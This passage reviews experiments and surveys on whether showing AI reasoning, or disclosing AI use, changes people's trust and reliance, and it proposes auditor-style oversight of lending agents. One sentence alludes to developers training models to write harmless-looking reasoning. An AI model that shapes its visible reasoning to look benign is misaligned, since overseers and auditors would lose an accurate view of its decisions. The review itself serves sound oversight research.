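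In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested this on 752 people recruited online, who played hiring managers. Each participant judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, they saw scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience, along with ten past hiring decisions from which to infer what the employer wanted. For the other 20, they also saw a score for personality fit, which counted for more in the right answer than either education or experience. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, never saw that score, and the researchers told participants so.

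For each candidate, participants made a decision by themselves, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct one. One group saw only a spinner with the words "AI is thinking", another saw one paragraph of reasoning, and the third saw three paragraphs.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, without the fit score | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
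| Agreement with the AI, with the fit score | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Fall in agreement, in percentage points | 11.5 | 8.7 | 9.0 |
| Gain in accuracy from the fit score, in percentage points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Participants who saw reasoning followed the AI more often, and the difference was larger once they had information that the AI lacked. Three paragraphs of reasoning had about the same effect as one. All the increases in agreement were statistically significant except the one for brief reasoning without the fit score, which was borderline (p = 0.053).

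In the first half, agreeing with the AI more often helped slightly, because the experiment's design made the AI better than a person with the same information. In the second half, participants with the fit score could beat the AI, so they should have overruled it more often, but those who had read its reasoning were slower to do so. A loan officer could make the same mistake by deferring to an agent's tidy argument about an applicant's missed payments, even though he had met her and knew that someone with a similar name lived on her street.

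The effect on any one person is small, since four percentage points is less than one extra agreement in 20 candidates. The gain in accuracy may also have been smaller partly because reasoning had already raised accuracy a little in the first half, leaving less room to improve. The agreement figures are therefore stronger evidence than the accuracy figures that participants underused what they knew.

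A bigger problem is that Chen and colleagues had a model rewrite the "reasoning" because Gemini's original text was too long to show. The extensive version had to give three reasons "that support the final decision", in the first person, as if the writer were still working things out. The brief version had to end in a clear decision. These instructions left little room for doubts that might have warned a reader. The experiment is therefore good evidence about polished, one-sided summaries, which are close to what many commercial products display, but weaker evidence about raw chains of thought.

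### Can readers tell when the answer is wrong?

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used raw reasoning text from DeepSeek R1. They gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants could follow the problems but not solve them. Each participant saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly. The five groups had 25 people each.

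| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Found the explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| Raw chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures don't support this for the raw traces. People who read those accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, so the traces seem to have helped. The conclusion better fits the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Showing arguments for and against did best at stopping people from accepting wrong answers, but each group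 made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

The most useful finding may be that participants judged answers more accurately when they found the raw reasoning unhelpful. They accepted only 36% of those answers and judged 67% correctly, compared with 87% accepted and 56% judged correctly when they found the reasoning helpful. Most of the answers with unhelpful reasoning were wrong, so a confused chain of thought worked as a warning. A summariser that turns the confusion into fluent prose would remove that warning.

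Readers are less likely to notice a missing step in AI reasoning than a contradiction or an invented detail. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral judgement about a scene with a picture and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants reported an error in 69% of cases where the reasoning contradicted itself, 66% where it made up a detail, and 39% where it left out an important step, compared with 15.5% where the reasoning was sound. A confident tone made them less likely to report an error but did not change how much they said they trusted the system.

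So if the agent's reasoning leaves out the applicant's postcode, the loan officer may well not notice.

In the same experiment, people's trust in the system correlated strongly (0.82) with their agreement with its verdict. Park and colleagues see this as a sign that people skip the reasoning when they like the conclusion. That is probably part of the explanation, but someone who thinks a verdict is right also has some reason to trust the system that produced it. These two explanations are hard to separate on moral questions, because there is often no agreed answer.

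People can spot errors in reasoning much more reliably when the steps are easy to check. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in reasoning about arithmetic, logic and factual questions. Their 50 participants, recruited in university classes, found the faulty step 95.5% of the time in plain step-by-step text and raised false alarms on 7.7% of sound examples. With a format that set out a plan before carrying it out, those figures were 57.1% and 19.2%. Yet more participants chose the planned format as their favourite. A bank that picks the display its staff like best could therefore end up with more mistakes.

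### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers showed people. Chen and colleagues showed readers a case for the recommendation, and the readers followed the recommendation. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) reports that supporting arguments from a language model made implausible answers seem more plausible, but made highly plausible correct answers seem less so. Other studies test more general explanations, which don't tell people whether a particular answer is wrong. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) gave people looking for health information explanations of how language models work, and found no significant effect on their trust (p = 0.071) or on their confidence in deciding whether to rely on the model.

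How much the raw text helps also depends on what the reader already knows. In the exam-problem study, participants who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 59% of answers correctly with the raw text and 47% without it. Those who said they already knew the solution judged 64% correctly with the text and 80% without it. The groups are small, but the pattern is plausible, because the text gives a novice some basis for judging the answer and may distract someone who could simply check it.

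Being able to check an AI's claims seems to matter most for trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, while people who used its explanations tended to trust it more. The distrust may have come before the checking, since one participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

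Citing sources can also raise trust more than the sources justify. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, but also one in which citations raised trust despite giving weak support. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), people tend to trust output with references even when the references are fabricated, and their trust typically falls once they look the references up, though they rarely do so systematically.

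Some studies report a clear benefit. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations, which raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. With so few people and one kind of task, the study shows that explanations can help but gives little evidence of how often they do. Greater confidence is fine when accuracy also rises, but the volunteers might have become more confident even if the explanations had been wrong.

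These results support giving the loan officer a screen that puts the credit file next to each reason, includes the case against the recommendation, and keeps the agent's doubts. Better layout would also help him follow the text. *ReTrace* (Felder and Miller, 2025) found that readers understood interactive diagrams of a model's reasoning better than raw text and found them less effort to read. The bank might also make him decide before he sees the recommendation, but that won't be enough by itself, because participants in the hiring experiment did this and still deferred too much.

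### Admitting that AI was involved

People may also trust an organisation less simply because it used AI. In all 13 experiments in *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025), participants trusted people or organisations that said they had used AI in their work less than those that did not say so.

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes research with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Softer wording, such as saying that a human had reviewed the output, did not prevent the loss of trust. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a similar "AI penalty" in a survey experiment with 547 people, who viewed messages more negatively when AI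 had written or helped to write them.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the effect to legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job properly. In a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, they break legitimacy down into whether the work seems typical, committed and authentic. A manager who has ChatGPT shortlist candidates, for example, may seem to have skipped her own part of the job. The effect was weaker among people who like technology and think AI is accurate, but it did not disappear.

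Participants in these experiments learned only that someone had used AI, so the experiments don't test whether showing a system's reasoning lowers trust. The fall in trust may also be justified. A student who expected a professor to read her essay learns something relevant when she is told that the professor used AI. Borrowers may be less surprised than students, because lenders have used automated scoring for decades, but Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people already knew about the AI.

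In the experiments, trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when the organisation disclosed it. If disclosure lowered trust in a bank by 16 points and exposure lowered it by 32, silence would preserve more trust on average only if the chance of exposure were below one half. Audits and compulsory registers make exposure more likely, so they can give organisations a reason to disclose even if nobody rewards disclosure directly.

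### What people say they want

The largest recent survey covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) reports that 46% were willing to trust AI systems, although 66% used AI with some regularity. People had become less trusting than in the researchers' earlier study of 17 countries, completed before ChatGPT's release in 2022. KPMG, which sells consulting and auditing, helped fund the work, but University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) states that the university team did the research independently.

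The interviews ended in January 2025, so the answers predate the Hugging Face attack and the rest of the 2026 incidents. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* cites a lower figure from the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer, that 32% of Americans trust AI. The two surveys asked different people, and probably different questions, so the gap between their figures may mean very little.

In the Melbourne survey, 70% of people thought regulation was needed, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. This shows clear public support for government action, but it doesn't establish that regulation would make people trust AI, or that the trust would be deserved.

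Stated wishes for transparency have the same weakness. A person may sincerely say that she would trust a bank more if it published its agent's reasoning, then never read it, or read it and be persuaded by a bad argument. People also generally say they value openness about AI use, but participants in the disclosure experiments penalised it. To learn what transparency does, researchers have to provide it to some people and not others and compare their behaviour.

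The Melbourne survey suggests that people's attitudes to AI are a poor guide to how they use it, which fits O'Neill's warning about opinion polls. Fewer than half of people were willing to trust AI, yet 66% relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% were making mistakes in their work because of it.

### Relying on those who can read it

Most people will never read a chain of thought. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) notes that ordinary users have no established way to inspect one. The case for transparency may therefore depend more on whether people can rely on auditors, courts and journalists to read the reasoning for them than on what they can read themselves.

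*Beyond Abstract Compliance* (Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell, 2026) draws on research that describes people as trusting a combination of institutions, professionals and means of holding them to account, rather than an AI system alone. A patient who accepts an AI-assisted diagnosis is mostly trusting her doctor and the hospital. If that is right, evidence that lay readers handle an AI's reasoning badly is not a reason to withhold it from experts, though how well experts handle it also needs testing.

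Aviation is the most encouraging precedent. After a crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board reads the flight-recorder data on passengers' behalf and publishes what it finds. The Board is separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the airlines, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the manufacturer. The law stops it from releasing cockpit voice recordings but lets it publish the relevant parts of the transcript. Lawyers can't use its reports as evidence in suits for damages, which makes it easier for companies and crews to be frank. A similar arrangement for AI could reduce the pressure on developers to train their models to write harmless-looking reasoning.

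Accident investigation has helped make flying very safe, but it is harder to prove that it made people trust airlines. Passengers may trust them simply because planes seldom crash. The Board also can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, and it relies on manufacturers and airlines for technical help with its inquiries, much as METR relies on the companies it evaluates.

The public sometimes relies on people who have access to the evidence but also have reasons not to look hard enough. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor data triggered software that pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the work of approving the aircraft to Boeing's own employees, so no independent expert had checked everything. Similarly, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company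 Enron before it collapsed in 2001. In 2000, the firm had earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services.

An intermediary therefore has to deserve reliance just as an AI system does. Like a loan officer who accepts every recommendation, an auditor who approves every lending agent is right when an agent is sound but never catches one that isn't. The applicant can't check the auditor's reading of an agent's reasoning, but she may be able to learn who pays him, how often he has refused approval, and whether agents he approved later went wrong.

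That last kind of evidence is much scarcer in lending than in aviation. A wrongly refused loan, unlike a plane crash, gets almost no publicity, and even the person refused may not know that the decision was wrong. An auditor of lending agents would therefore have to pick refusals at random, check the facts with the applicants, and publish how many were mistaken.

In court, each side can hire an expert to challenge the other's interpretation, but courts hear only the disputes that somebody brings. Journalists can look for cases nobody has brought, though they usually depend on leaks or on what companies and auditors publish. The experiments on disclosure suggest that journalists still have some power, because exposure by an outsider reduced trust more than an admission did.

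Some people will have good reason to stay unconvinced. Amugongo and colleagues point to research on people who distrust AI, regardless of formal standards, because they have experienced surveillance, discrimination or exclusion. If lenders have turned away an applicant's neighbours for decades, a certificate from an auditor the bank chose is weak evidence that things have changed. She might reasonably give more weight to an auditor her community helped choose, and to a published count of refusals that lenders have since reversed.
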